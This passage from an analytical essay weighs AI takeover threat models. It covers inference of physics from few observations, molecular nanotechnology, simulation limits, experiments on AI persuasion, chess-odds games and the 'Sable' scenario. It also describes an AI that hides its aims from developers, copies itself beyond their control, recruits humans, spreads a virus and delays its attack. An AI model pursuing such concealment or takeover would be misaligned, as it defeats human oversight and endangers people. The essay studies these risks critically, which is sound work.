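Defenders can dispute both factors. *G* may not be much longer than *C*, because the length of a theory depends on the language you write it in. Einstein's equations are very short for anyone who finds curved geometry as natural as we find flat geometry, and a superintelligence might have explored curved geometry thoroughly before it saw any frames. Besides the fall, the frames show solid objects, light and living things. A purely Newtonian world probably couldn't contain apples, since their atoms depend on quantum mechanics. A system that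 searched for simple laws that could produce apples might arrive at ours.

titotal had prepared for this. The apple and the grass in the essay's illustrations were computer graphics, and the software that drew them used neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A reader objected that real photographs contain much more background detail than these did. That's true, but a system with nothing except the pictures would also have to work out that they were photographs.

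Another reader pointed out that a hypothesis must specify not only the laws but also the planet, the apple, the camera and how light becomes numbers in a file. An ideal reasoner counts all of these bits equally, so it may prefer messier laws that connect more simply to the picture. The defender thought a megabyte might be enough for the connection, but nobody in the discussion calculated it. Since nobody can run AIXI, a real system would need some other way to find the right hypothesis.

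The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. titotal disputes that a few frames would make Newton's gravity highly probable and Einstein's decently likely, and the calculations above support that objection. The defenders mostly argue that general relativity would be somewhere among the theories the system considers. This may well be right, but a system that lists short theories could have listed it before the first frame, so seeing the apple contributes very little. One defender declined to argue for the three-frame claim because they thought nothing important depended on it.

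A real AI would have libraries of physics, as titotal acknowledges, and could probably draw conclusions from past experiments far faster than people did. But for most threat models or safety plans, having the right theory on a list of candidates isn't enough, because whoever builds a machine has to know which theory is true, at least to the accuracy the machine requires.

### Asking AI to rediscover relativity

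Einstein is a better example than the apple of how far thought can go. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that no one could have found general relativity by looking for patterns in the few observations available to Einstein. Einstein first had to propose a new explanation, which philosophers call abduction, and then deduce its consequences. Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly do the deductions but is "structurally incapable" of the first step.

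Einstein's work also shows how thought can go wrong without data. In 1911 he predicted about half the correct bending of starlight by the Sun. He reached the correct figure in 1915 by improving the theory, four years before astronomers measured it during an eclipse. But he had some data to check the theory against, because astronomers had known about Mercury's odd orbit since 1859, and the finished theory accounted for it.

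In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could produce general relativity. This would test a much weaker claim than the apple claim, because the AI would already have special relativity, centuries of astronomy and Einstein's comparison of gravity with acceleration, which he first made in 1907. Success would show how much a system can work out from a rich record of experiments, but it would be little evidence about whether a system could manage without one.

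Several teams have since built language models from old texts. The science writer Philip Ball surveyed them in *Nature*, and *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?") (张, 2026) summarises the findings. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, along with descriptions of observations that physicists of the time couldn't explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of a photon. But the model didn't develop this idea, and most of its answers imitated the language of old physics without making progress.

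A larger model, talkie, has 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report training it on 260 billion tokens, or fragments of words, from English texts published before 1931. They also tested whether such models could learn to write computer programs from a few examples, although the training texts predate digital computers. The models solved some problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model turned a program for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

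Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Some old books have modern introductions, and archives misdate some documents. Levine and colleagues filtered their texts, but talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations. If a model with a 1911 cut-off did produce general relativity, sceptics would reasonably ask whether its training data had included the theory.

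These models are also far weaker than the best current systems. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists a 1900 model from Hla with only 3.29 billion parameters. Old text is scarce, and much of it comes from poor scans. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on copies that people had typed out. They hope eventually to build a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. So these models' failure on Hassabis's test is little evidence about a superintelligence, and the test can't be run fairly on the strongest models because their training data includes Einstein's work.

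A different experiment avoids the problem by using a model trained only on orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a neural network that learned to accurately predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. The researchers then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and worked out what law of gravity its answers implied. The law was nonsense, and it changed depending on which solar systems they looked at. The network had learned many local rules of thumb instead of a single law like Newton's.

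The network didn't lack data, and the law it missed can be written in one line. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't imply an understanding of the cause, and a reason not to infer from a model's forecasts that it could invent a new technology. But the experiment tested only one small network with one kind of training. Another system, or the same one trained to look for short formulas, might have found the law easily.

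In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) think the whole field has drifted towards prediction. Early programs searched for explicit equations, while the best-known recent successes forecast the weather or predict the shapes of proteins without producing equations. The paper sorts discoveries into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. It gives examples of the first two by AI, but has only a question mark for frameworks, the category that includes general relativity. On this view, AI lacks the skill of choosing the right question or principle to start from.

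A lack of knowledge of existing physics is no longer the obvious obstacle for AI models. A Yale-led team of physicists reviewed 250 answers that models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics mistakes, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Most of the rest came from faulty questions or marking. After corrections, the best scores rose to 94%.

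Zahavy's word "structurally" also looks too strong after this year's results in mathematics. In May, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the orbit experiment, called the result a genuine conceptual advance. The AI introduced some small new abstractions, though Mullainathan thought it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. Mathematics is a favourable case for invention by thought alone, since proofs don't require physical experiments.

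Researchers are trying to design better tests. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose testing whether an AI can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses invented worlds with their own laws. A model has to find a regularity, state it so that somebody else could apply it, use it to make predictions and review the result. Invented worlds would let researchers test the strongest models without worrying that the models had already read the answers. Researchers could also vary how many observations a model gets, to measure how many it needs to find a law, which is the question in the apple dispute.

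### Molecular machines

Threat models rarely require an AI to discover new fundamental physics. They more often require it to design a technology from known physics, and the standard example is molecular nanotechnology. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the technical details in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and press them together so that they bonded where the designer wanted. By repeating such steps, the machines could build stiff, diamond-like objects atom by atom, including more machines. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to master this process, which is called molecular manufacturing.

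Living cells are the best argument that machines like Drexler's are possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a molecular machine that joins amino acids in an order set by a genetic message. However, it works in water and makes flexible chains that fold by themselves, while Drexler's machines would work in a vacuum and place atoms directly into a rigid solid. In a published exchange with Drexler in 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to control atoms this way. Drexler answered that his designs didn't need such fingers. The exchange didn't settle who was right about the chemistry.

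Experimenters have carried out some of the simplest steps. In 1989, physicists at IBM used the tip of a scanning microscope to slide 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. In 2003, a Japanese group reported that it had used only mechanical contact to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put another in the gap. From 2008, a British government grant funded a group under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham to explore this kind of chemistry. Diamond turned out to be very hard to work with, and much of the group's published work was on silicon.

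A second 2023 essay by the writer who rebutted the falling-apple claim reviewed this record and concluded that diamond nanotechnology was still at a very early stage. Researchers had done detailed computer studies of possible tools and reactions but hardly any experiments, and nobody had built even a simple diamond structure the way Drexler described. The essay judged it very unlikely that an AI could get from there to working machines quickly and in secret.

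Progress since then has been small. Researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies have repeatedly used specially made molecules on a silicon surface to pull hydrogen atoms off a microscope's probe. This is one operation, and a useful factory would need an enormous number of different ones in sequence. Nobody has publicly demonstrated an assembler of the kind Drexler proposed.

This record is weaker evidence about a superintelligence than it may seem, because few people have worked on the problem and they had little money. A field can stand still for thirty years because it is very difficult or because hardly anyone is trying, and here both are probably true. An AI that could do the work of thousands of researchers might therefore make progress where so few have tried. But it would have very little data to learn from, and if progress is limited by laboratory work, thousands of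 extra theorists wouldn't remove that limit.

### Simulation instead of experiment

A superintelligence might try to replace most of the missing experiments with simulations. We know extremely well which equations govern atoms and electrons, but they are hard to solve because an exact description has to cover every combination of positions the electrons could have.

Take benzene, a ring of six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, which has 42 electrons. Suppose you divide the space around it very coarsely, with ten points along each of three axes. Each electron can then be at any of 10³ points, so an exact description needs a number for each of

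(10³)⁴² = 10¹²⁶

combinations. No ordinary computer could ever store that, and a molecular machine would have many thousands of atoms. A third 2023 essay by the same physicist used this exponential growth to argue that computation has limits that AI won't simply remove.

Critics of the argument pointed out that chemists simulate molecules differently. They mostly use density functional theory, which tracks the amount of electron charge at each point and ignores the combinations. On the same grid, that takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. A theorem from 1964 guarantees that some formula would make this approach exact, but nobody knows it, so chemists use approximations. These are often good but sometimes badly wrong. The standard ones put the band gap of silicon, the property that makes it useful in electronics, at around 0.6 electronvolts, but the measured value is 1.1.

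AI is already improving the approximations. In 2025, Microsoft researchers released Skala, a neural network that supplies part of the missing formula. They trained it on highly accurate calculations for small molecules, which take a great deal of computation, and it came close to their accuracy with much less. The training data came mainly from computers rather than new laboratory work, which is good evidence that simulation can replace some experiments. A superintelligence could presumably take this much further.

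An engineer can also choose things that are easy to simulate. Drexler argued in 1981 that designing a new protein might be easier than predicting how a natural one folds, because the designer can pick a chain that folds in an obvious way. He was right. In 2003, a group under the biochemist David Baker designed a protein called Top7 with a shape unknown in nature and made it in the laboratory. Its structure matched the design to within about the width of an atom, many years before anyone could reliably predict the shapes of natural proteins. An engineer doesn't need to be able to simulate every molecule to build a machine out of the predictable ones.

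But a simulation only covers what someone puts into it. In experiments with single atoms, researchers often don't know the exact shape of the probe's tip or what has stuck to it, and both can determine what happens. They can't learn this from better equations. They have to examine the tip, and then improve it or find a method that doesn't depend on it. CBN's researchers addressed this problem by using the molecules on the surface to image the probe.

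Errors also build up when each stage of a project depends on the one before. Suppose a new kind of machine takes ten stages to develop, and at each stage a design that looks good in simulation works half the time. Without testing, the chance that all ten work is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. If the designer can test each stage and try again, the project takes an average of 20 attempts. If the simulations are right 99% of the time, the untested project has about a 90% chance of success. The need for intermediate experiments therefore depends heavily on how reliable the simulations are, and nobody can establish that for an entirely new kind of machine without checking some of them against experiments.

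### What a failed example proves

Yudkowsky has a reply to these objections that doesn't depend on nanotechnology. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that a powerful AI would kill everyone, he described a scenario involving molecular machines and called it a "lower-bound model". He meant that a superintelligence would do at least as well as the best plan he could think of, and would use a better one if it found one. Finding a flaw in his example therefore doesn't show that people are safe.

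He is right that refuting one plan doesn't refute the others. But a plan sets a lower bound on what a superintelligence could achieve only if the plan would work. Clearing a one-metre fence shows that you can jump at least a metre, but imagining a jump over a ten-metre fence shows nothing about how high you can jump. Critics who doubt the nanotechnology are questioning whether the plan sets any bound at all. A defender can still say that the AI would find some other way, but that claim then has to rest on general arguments about more intelligent opponents, because the example no longer supports it.

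The nanotechnology example is probably persuasive because it is concrete and has a technical literature behind it, and it deserves some weight for that reason. *Nanosystems* is a serious argument that molecular factories are possible, and the existence of ribosomes is a better one. Neither shows that a system could go from present knowledge to a working factory with few experiments, the step that makes the scenario so sudden.

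### Protein structures

Both sides claim protein structure prediction as support. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists wanted to predict the shape from the sequence. In the late 1960s, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein couldn't find its shape by trying every possibility. If each of a chain's 100 links can take three positions, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, arrangements. Trying them all at ten trillion a second would take over 10²⁷ years, yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

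In early versions of Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario, an AI designed proteins, and he recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem without planet-sized computers. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered a contest to predict protein structures that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was just under one ångström, roughly the width of an atom, while the next best group's was 2.8 ångströms. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that the objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2.

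AlphaFold showed that protein shapes can be predicted without an exhaustive search, which would take far too long. But it learned to do this from known structures rather than from physics. Experimenters had found about 170,000 of them since the 1950s, mostly by growing crystals of proteins and firing X-rays at them. The Protein Data Bank, which collects the structures, has put the average cost of each at about $100,000, so the training data cost something like $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares each protein with related ones from other species, because two links in the chain that tend to change together as proteins evolve are probably touching. Its accuracy fell noticeably when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare, so it relied on evolutionary data as well as laboratory experiments.

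A superintelligence in 1971, when the Protein Data Bank opened with seven structures, couldn't have used AlphaFold's method, because the data that method needs didn't exist. It might have simulated the physics of folding instead. In 2011, researchers in New York simulated the folding of twelve proteins on a purpose-built supercomputer, using simplified equations for the forces between atoms. But the proteins were unusually small and quick to fold, and chemists had adjusted the equations to agree with experiments. Perhaps a superintelligence would have found a better physical method that people still haven't discovered. AlphaFold's success isn't evidence either way, because it relied on the data.

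The case therefore supports the discovery premise in areas where a large body of relevant data already exists. There are probably many such areas, because scientists collect far more data than they have time to analyse. It doesn't support the premise for diamond nanotechnology, where nobody has anything like 170,000 successful examples.

### Finding the scarce input

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Economists similarly ask how much more a farm or factory would produce with a little more of one input, such as land or labour, and the same amount of everything else. Extra intelligence may help enormously when a project has plenty of data and equipment but nobody can see what the data mean, though it may hardly help when the project is waiting for a crop to grow.

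He listed several things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, the necessary data may not exist, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People may also refuse permission or be slow to change, and some things are physically impossible. His example of missing data was particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He therefore doubted that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a larger accelerator sooner.

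The main obstacle to progress can change over time, even within one field. Researchers studying protein structures lacked data in 1971, and by the late 2010s they lacked a good method for using the data. In 1911, physicists needed a new idea more than new measurements to arrive at general relativity, which is why one exceptional physicist could make so much difference. An AI that sees only three frames of an apple, by contrast, doesn't have enough measurements to work from.

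A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on experiments, and an AI speeds up the thinking by a factor *s*. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, even infinitely fast thought would only make the project twice as fast. Thinking would have to take up at least nine-tenths of the time for the project to become ten times as fast.

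Yet Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He was this optimistic because he expected a clever system to eventually get around many of the obstacles that slow experiments, for example by inventing better instruments or running more experiments in parallel.

A superintelligence could also choose its experiments better. If there are a million possible explanations and one of them is right, a researcher who tests them one at a time will need about half a million tests on average. A researcher who can always design a yes-or-no test that rules out half of the remaining explanations needs only 20, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. At one test a week, the first researcher would take almost 10,000 years and the second about five months. The second researcher still has to spend those five months running tests, and will find the right explanation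 only if it is among the million.

The objection that a superintelligence would still need experiments is weak unless the critic can say how many it would need and how long each would take. Some teams are already connecting AI systems that plan experiments to robots that carry them out, which shortens the wait. But the claim that a superintelligence would be much smarter than us doesn't establish the discovery premise unless intelligence is what the project lacks. A project to build a diamond assembler seems to lack both ideas and laboratory results, and each new result would probably change which ideas were worth pursuing.

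### Judging an adversary

Defenders of these threat models sometimes reply that such estimates are irrelevant. They argue that if an AI might be an adversary, we should make the assumptions least convenient for us: its simulations are excellent, it needs only a few experiments, and it can get them done without anyone noticing.

As with the omnipotence test, such assumptions can justify a precaution, but they are not evidence that disaster is likely. The cautious assumption also depends on the plan. If people are relying on a superintelligence to invent a cure or a safety technique by a certain date, the cautious assumption is that it will need many slow experiments.

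Assuming the worst, that an AI could invent anything by thought alone, can weaken a defence because it leaves little reason to watch laboratories, equipment suppliers or unusual orders for materials. If the AI does need experiments, watching these would give people a chance to notice what it was doing.

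## Whether a superintelligence could persuade or overpower people

An AI that needs laboratories, factories or money has to get them from people, by persuading or overpowering them. Most takeover scenarios assume it can do both. Nobody can test either ability at the level these scenarios require, but researchers have run large experiments on how well language models change people's minds, and chess players have spent years testing how many pieces a superhuman program can give up and still win.

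### Talking people into things

The strongest claim about persuasion is that a superintelligence could talk almost anyone into almost anything. Its best-known support is a game that Yudkowsky first played in 2002. He played an AI locked in a computer, and the guard was a volunteer who thought no AI could persuade them. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky won if the guard agreed to let the AI out. He won the first two games. He later played three more with thousands of dollars at stake, winning one and losing two.

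He has not published the conversations, so nobody else can tell what persuaded the guards. The games are still some evidence, because each guard expected to hold out and three of them didn't. But the guards knew that nothing would really escape if they gave in, and five games are too few to show how often even a human could persuade a guard.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much talking to a language model changed people's political views. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chats lasted nine minutes on average, and the 707 statements covered most of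 British politics.

The most persuasive model without special training, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved people about 12 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, instructions and training would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains were slow. If one model took *C*₁ units of computing power to train and another took *C*₂, the fitted difference between them was

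1.59 × log₁₀(*C*₂/*C*₁) points.

A model with 100 times the computing power would therefore gain about 3 points. To gain 50 points, it would need about 10³¹ times as much. That extrapolation is unreliable because the models in the study covered less than a hundred-thousandfold range, but the trend doesn't support the idea that size alone leads to unlimited persuasion.

Training made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of a dozen replies would change someone's mind most. With its help, a small model that could run on a laptop improved from about 6 points to 9, which made it roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A superintelligence might find much better methods, so the slow gains from size don't limit how persuasive it could be.

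Giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although many people imagine that a manipulative AI would find the one argument that works on a particular person. The models were more persuasive when they filled the conversation with facts, or with claims that sounded like facts, since the most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce more false claims. However, the models knew only a few details about each person and their reasons for holding a view. An AI that had read someone's messages for years would have far more information for tailoring its arguments.

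### Against the best human persuaders

If people were already close to the limit of persuasion, AI couldn't beat the best of them by much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this with 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

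Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, tournament winners by 7.2, debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 13. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. Those debaters moved opinions by 9.7 points, still about 4 points less than the AI. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

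This is good evidence that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans, at least in typed conversations with strangers. The AI's advantage seems to come from writing faster and at greater length. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

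The experiment found that AI can say more than a champion debater in the same time, but found no sign that it understands people's minds better. A defender of the strong claim can fairly reply that speed is an advantage, as it was for Vinge's prisoner, and that nobody will force a hostile AI to slow down. But if the advantage comes from supplying more information, it probably levels off once people can't read any faster.

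The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

### From opinions to actions

A person whose opinion moves 13 points on a scale has not agreed to do anything. An average shift of 13 points could also mean either that everyone moved by that amount or that about one person in eight completely reversed their opinion while the rest did not change theirs. The second case would help an AI that can use any willing helper, but not one that needs to persuade a particular general.

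Opinions about familiar subjects seem harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) discusses an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 US presidential election, in which chatbots moved support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by only 2 or 3 points out of 100, though that is more than political advertising usually achieves. The effect was over 10 points on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, a subject on which fewer people had firm views.

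Some experiments have measured actions directly. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. In the experiments with professional persuaders, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

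The petition results also suggest that an AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their actions. The models and instructions that changed the most opinions weren't the ones that got the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Facts worked best for changing opinions but worst for getting signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already sympathised with the cause, so an AI looking for human helpers might do better by searching for people who already want what it offers than by trying to convert its opponents.

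All these actions were minor and harmless, and no ethics committee would approve an experiment that tried to talk people into anything much worse. The participants also had little reason to resist. A guard whose employer has warned them about manipulation, and who needs a colleague's approval to open the door, is much better able to resist. But the conversations lasted only minutes, and the AI couldn't offer money, make threats or build a friendship over a year.

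The experiments are therefore evidence that an AI could raise money, recruit sympathisers and win many arguments, but not that it could reliably make a chosen person do something disastrous. Brains may be too unpredictable for such precise control. A threat model that needs only the first kind of persuasion is much better supported.

### Winning without a queen

An AI that can't persuade people might try to defeat them, although people would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations. This resembles the old chess custom of giving "odds", in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces.

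In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, titotal, a casual player, played against the chess engine Stockfish and found that it couldn't reliably win without its queen. titotal took this as a warning against assuming that a superintelligence could overcome any disadvantage in resources.

Readers pointed out that Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will play perfectly, so it won't set a trap that a perfect player would see, even if its actual opponent would fall for it every time. One reader compared this to a hostile AI that doesn't send instructions for something dangerous to a laboratory because it assumes the staff are also superintelligent and would realise what the instructions were for.

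Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program, now has versions designed for odds games, in which the stronger player starts at a disadvantage. These versions trained against neural networks that imitate human players, so they choose moves that people find difficult. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports the results of three matches with Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) covers slower games against club players and masters. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a prize for beating the program when it starts without its queen and its opponent starts without one knight.

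| Leela plays without | Speed | Opponent | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | blitz | Nakamura | won 14–2 |
| a rook | blitz | Nakamura | won 9.5–4.5 |
| a rook | blitz | grandmasters in the world top 50 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| a queen (opponent without a knight) | blitz | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | lost 14–20 |
| a queen | bullet | Nakamura | drew the match |
| a rook | classical | players with an average rating of 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
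| two knights | classical | mostly junior players | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |

In blitz, each player has a few minutes for the whole game, and in bullet, about one minute. In the classical games, the humans had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela still played at blitz speed. Xiong was the only player to win the queen-for-knight prize, although masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the permitted speeds.

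In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a program rated 3,550, starting without its queen, would be an even match at blitz speed for someone rated between 2,300 and 2,400. A simple calculation gives only 1,750, taking a pawn as worth about 200 rating points and a queen as worth about nine pawns. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* quoted Kaufman's estimate as evidence of how much the specialised versions had improved. titotal was right that some handicap is enough to beat a superhuman player, but the Stockfish games made the necessary handicap seem much smaller than it is.

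The time allowed for a game matters almost as much as the piece advantage. Leela Chess Zero estimates that an international master rated about 2,400 can play evenly against Leela at rook odds in classical chess, whereas in blitz Leela performed like a 2,900 player. With more time, the humans could check for traps and trade pieces until few were left. Even so, nobody won at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%.

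Trading pieces helps the weaker player because it leaves the stronger side with fewer ways to create threats. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess described beating Leela, after about nine attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The reader exchanged pieces whenever possible, and by the end Leela had so few moves that the reader could check each one for danger. This is hopeful for anyone who wants to restrict a powerful AI, since a beginner beat a superhuman player by reducing its options.

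The statistics from these games probably overstate Leela's strength somewhat. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people move on to a harder challenge when they start winning, and that many play too fast because Leela plays quickly.

### What corresponds to a piece

The obvious real-world equivalents of chess pieces are money, computers, weapons and people who will follow orders. An AI running on a company's servers starts with far less of these than its human opponents have. It doesn't own the servers, and it depends on people for electricity and repairs. One commenter on the Stockfish games observed that intelligence is little help against a missile heading for your server farm at 800 kilometres an hour.

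Unlike chess pieces, however, people can change sides. If an AI can recruit some of its opponents, it gains resources that they lose, so the evidence on persuasion affects how large the AI's handicap is. Companies also give AI systems access to email, code and bank accounts without any persuasion, because the systems are useful. An AI may therefore have these resources before anyone knows there is a conflict.

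Unlike a chess player, an AI could also delay the contest until its position improves. In 2021, Yudkowsky described an AI that hides its intentions while its chance of victory rises from 90% to 99.9999%, and attacks only when waiting would gain it nothing more. Such an AI would not attack at a disadvantage comparable to queen odds. But the plan requires it to keep its intentions hidden and to gain strength faster than its possible opponents, including other AI systems that people might build or improve while it waits.

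People can also change the rules. During the Second World War, Germany forged large numbers of British banknotes in Operation Bernhard. A reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* used this to argue that a determined, inhuman opponent could easily bring down institutions such as money. Another replied that a government facing such an attack could issue new notes and use tax records to work out what everyone had owned. The reply is convincing if people notice the attack and have time to respond, so the speed of the contest matters here too.

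Leela's odds versions had also played over a million games by December 2025, and its developers could see what worked against people and adjust the program. An AI planning a takeover couldn't practice one that many times. It would have read an enormous amount about how people behave and talked to many millions of them. That would be useful preparation, but it is closer to studying chess books than to playing. Stockfish and Leela are both far stronger than any human, but only Leela, which was trained on human weaknesses, could win from so far behind, which suggests that this kind of practice matters.

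The chess results are good evidence that a large material advantage would not necessarily keep people safe. But they provide very little evidence about how large an advantage would be enough in a real conflict, because nobody knows how to convert real resources into an equivalent of chess pieces.

### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares spend the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a story about how an AI could overcome its handicap. A company trains an AI called Sable with a new technique that makes it think much better when it runs on many chips at once. Sable develops its own aims, hides them from its developers and copies itself onto computers they don't control. It makes and steals money and finds people to work for it. Later it spreads an engineered virus that gives people cancer. To find treatments and replace lost workers, the survivors give AI more and more computing power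 and responsibility. Sable eventually has robots to maintain its machines, develops molecular nanotechnology and no longer needs people.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts only the ending of its story about an AI called Sable, not the events that lead to it. The story is still useful because Sable begins with almost no material resources and acquires them by steps that a reader can examine. The early steps, such as earning money online and recruiting helpers, require roughly the kind of persuasion that experiments have measured. Making the virus depends on laboratory work succeeding without much testing, and the whole plan depends on nobody discovering Sable in time.

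Scott Alexander, who otherwise took the book's warning seriously, thought the story was needlessly like dramatic science fiction. He particularly objected to the new training technique, which gives Sable a sudden jump in ability just when the plot requires one. In a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the book's wider case also depends on AI becoming vastly more capable very quickly, and that the book hardly defends this assumption.

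This objection is stronger than one about the virus or the robots, because Sable might find substitutes for those. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems will probably attempt something similar first and fail where people can see them. Their developers could then learn from the failures, but the sudden jump prevents this. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. He expects developers who see an AI plotting to find reasons to carry on, and to feel relieved when the plotting disappears, even if the AI has only learned to hide it. Readers can judge this prediction by how companies respond to the warning signs they already have.

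Some critics go further and multiply the chances of all the steps together to argue that the story is very unlikely. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. An AI that has managed the first few steps is probably more capable than the critic assumed, which makes the later steps more likely, and if a step fails, the AI may have another option. Both points are fair, but they leave the conclusion as hard to falsify as the chess analogy did.

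### A threat that reverence can hide

Exaggerating what a superintelligence can do may lead people to miss dangers as well as imagine them. In the 2021 discussions, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, suggested that a superintelligence would first hurry to reach distant galaxies before they moved out of range, and could deal with the solar system later. Yudkowsky answered that people left alive might build a rival superintelligence, and that preventing this by killing them would take few resources. Tallinn agreed, and blamed "AI-reverence" for his overlooking this obvious way humans could still be a threat.

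Tallinn had pictured an AI so powerful that humans didn't matter to it, which made it seem less dangerous to people. Yudkowsky's AI has a motive to kill people because it can be harmed.

Tallinn then wondered whether people could use the threat they pose to influence the first such AI. Yudkowsky thought they couldn't, because he expected that a superintelligence would see through any bluff and could prepare a hidden first strike with nanotechnology. People would also have no way to check that the AI would keep a promise it made in return for them giving up their threat. This last problem is serious for any AI that people can't understand well. But the hidden strike depends on nanotechnology, so someone who doubts that the AI could develop it in secret has reason to think people would keep some bargaining power.

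### Takeover by ordinary ability

Other writers have tried to show that AI could defeat humanity without assuming that it would be much smarter than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could do this if there were enough of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year.

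The arithmetic is simple. Suppose training takes 10³⁰ calculations and one copy needs 10¹⁴ a second to work at human speed. Then the computing power used in training would run a single copy for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years, which is the same as 300 million copies for one year. If they all wanted to take power from humans, people would face something like a hostile country with a very large and highly skilled population. It could do research, earn money and pay humans to act for it. None of this requires a weapon that nobody can foresee.

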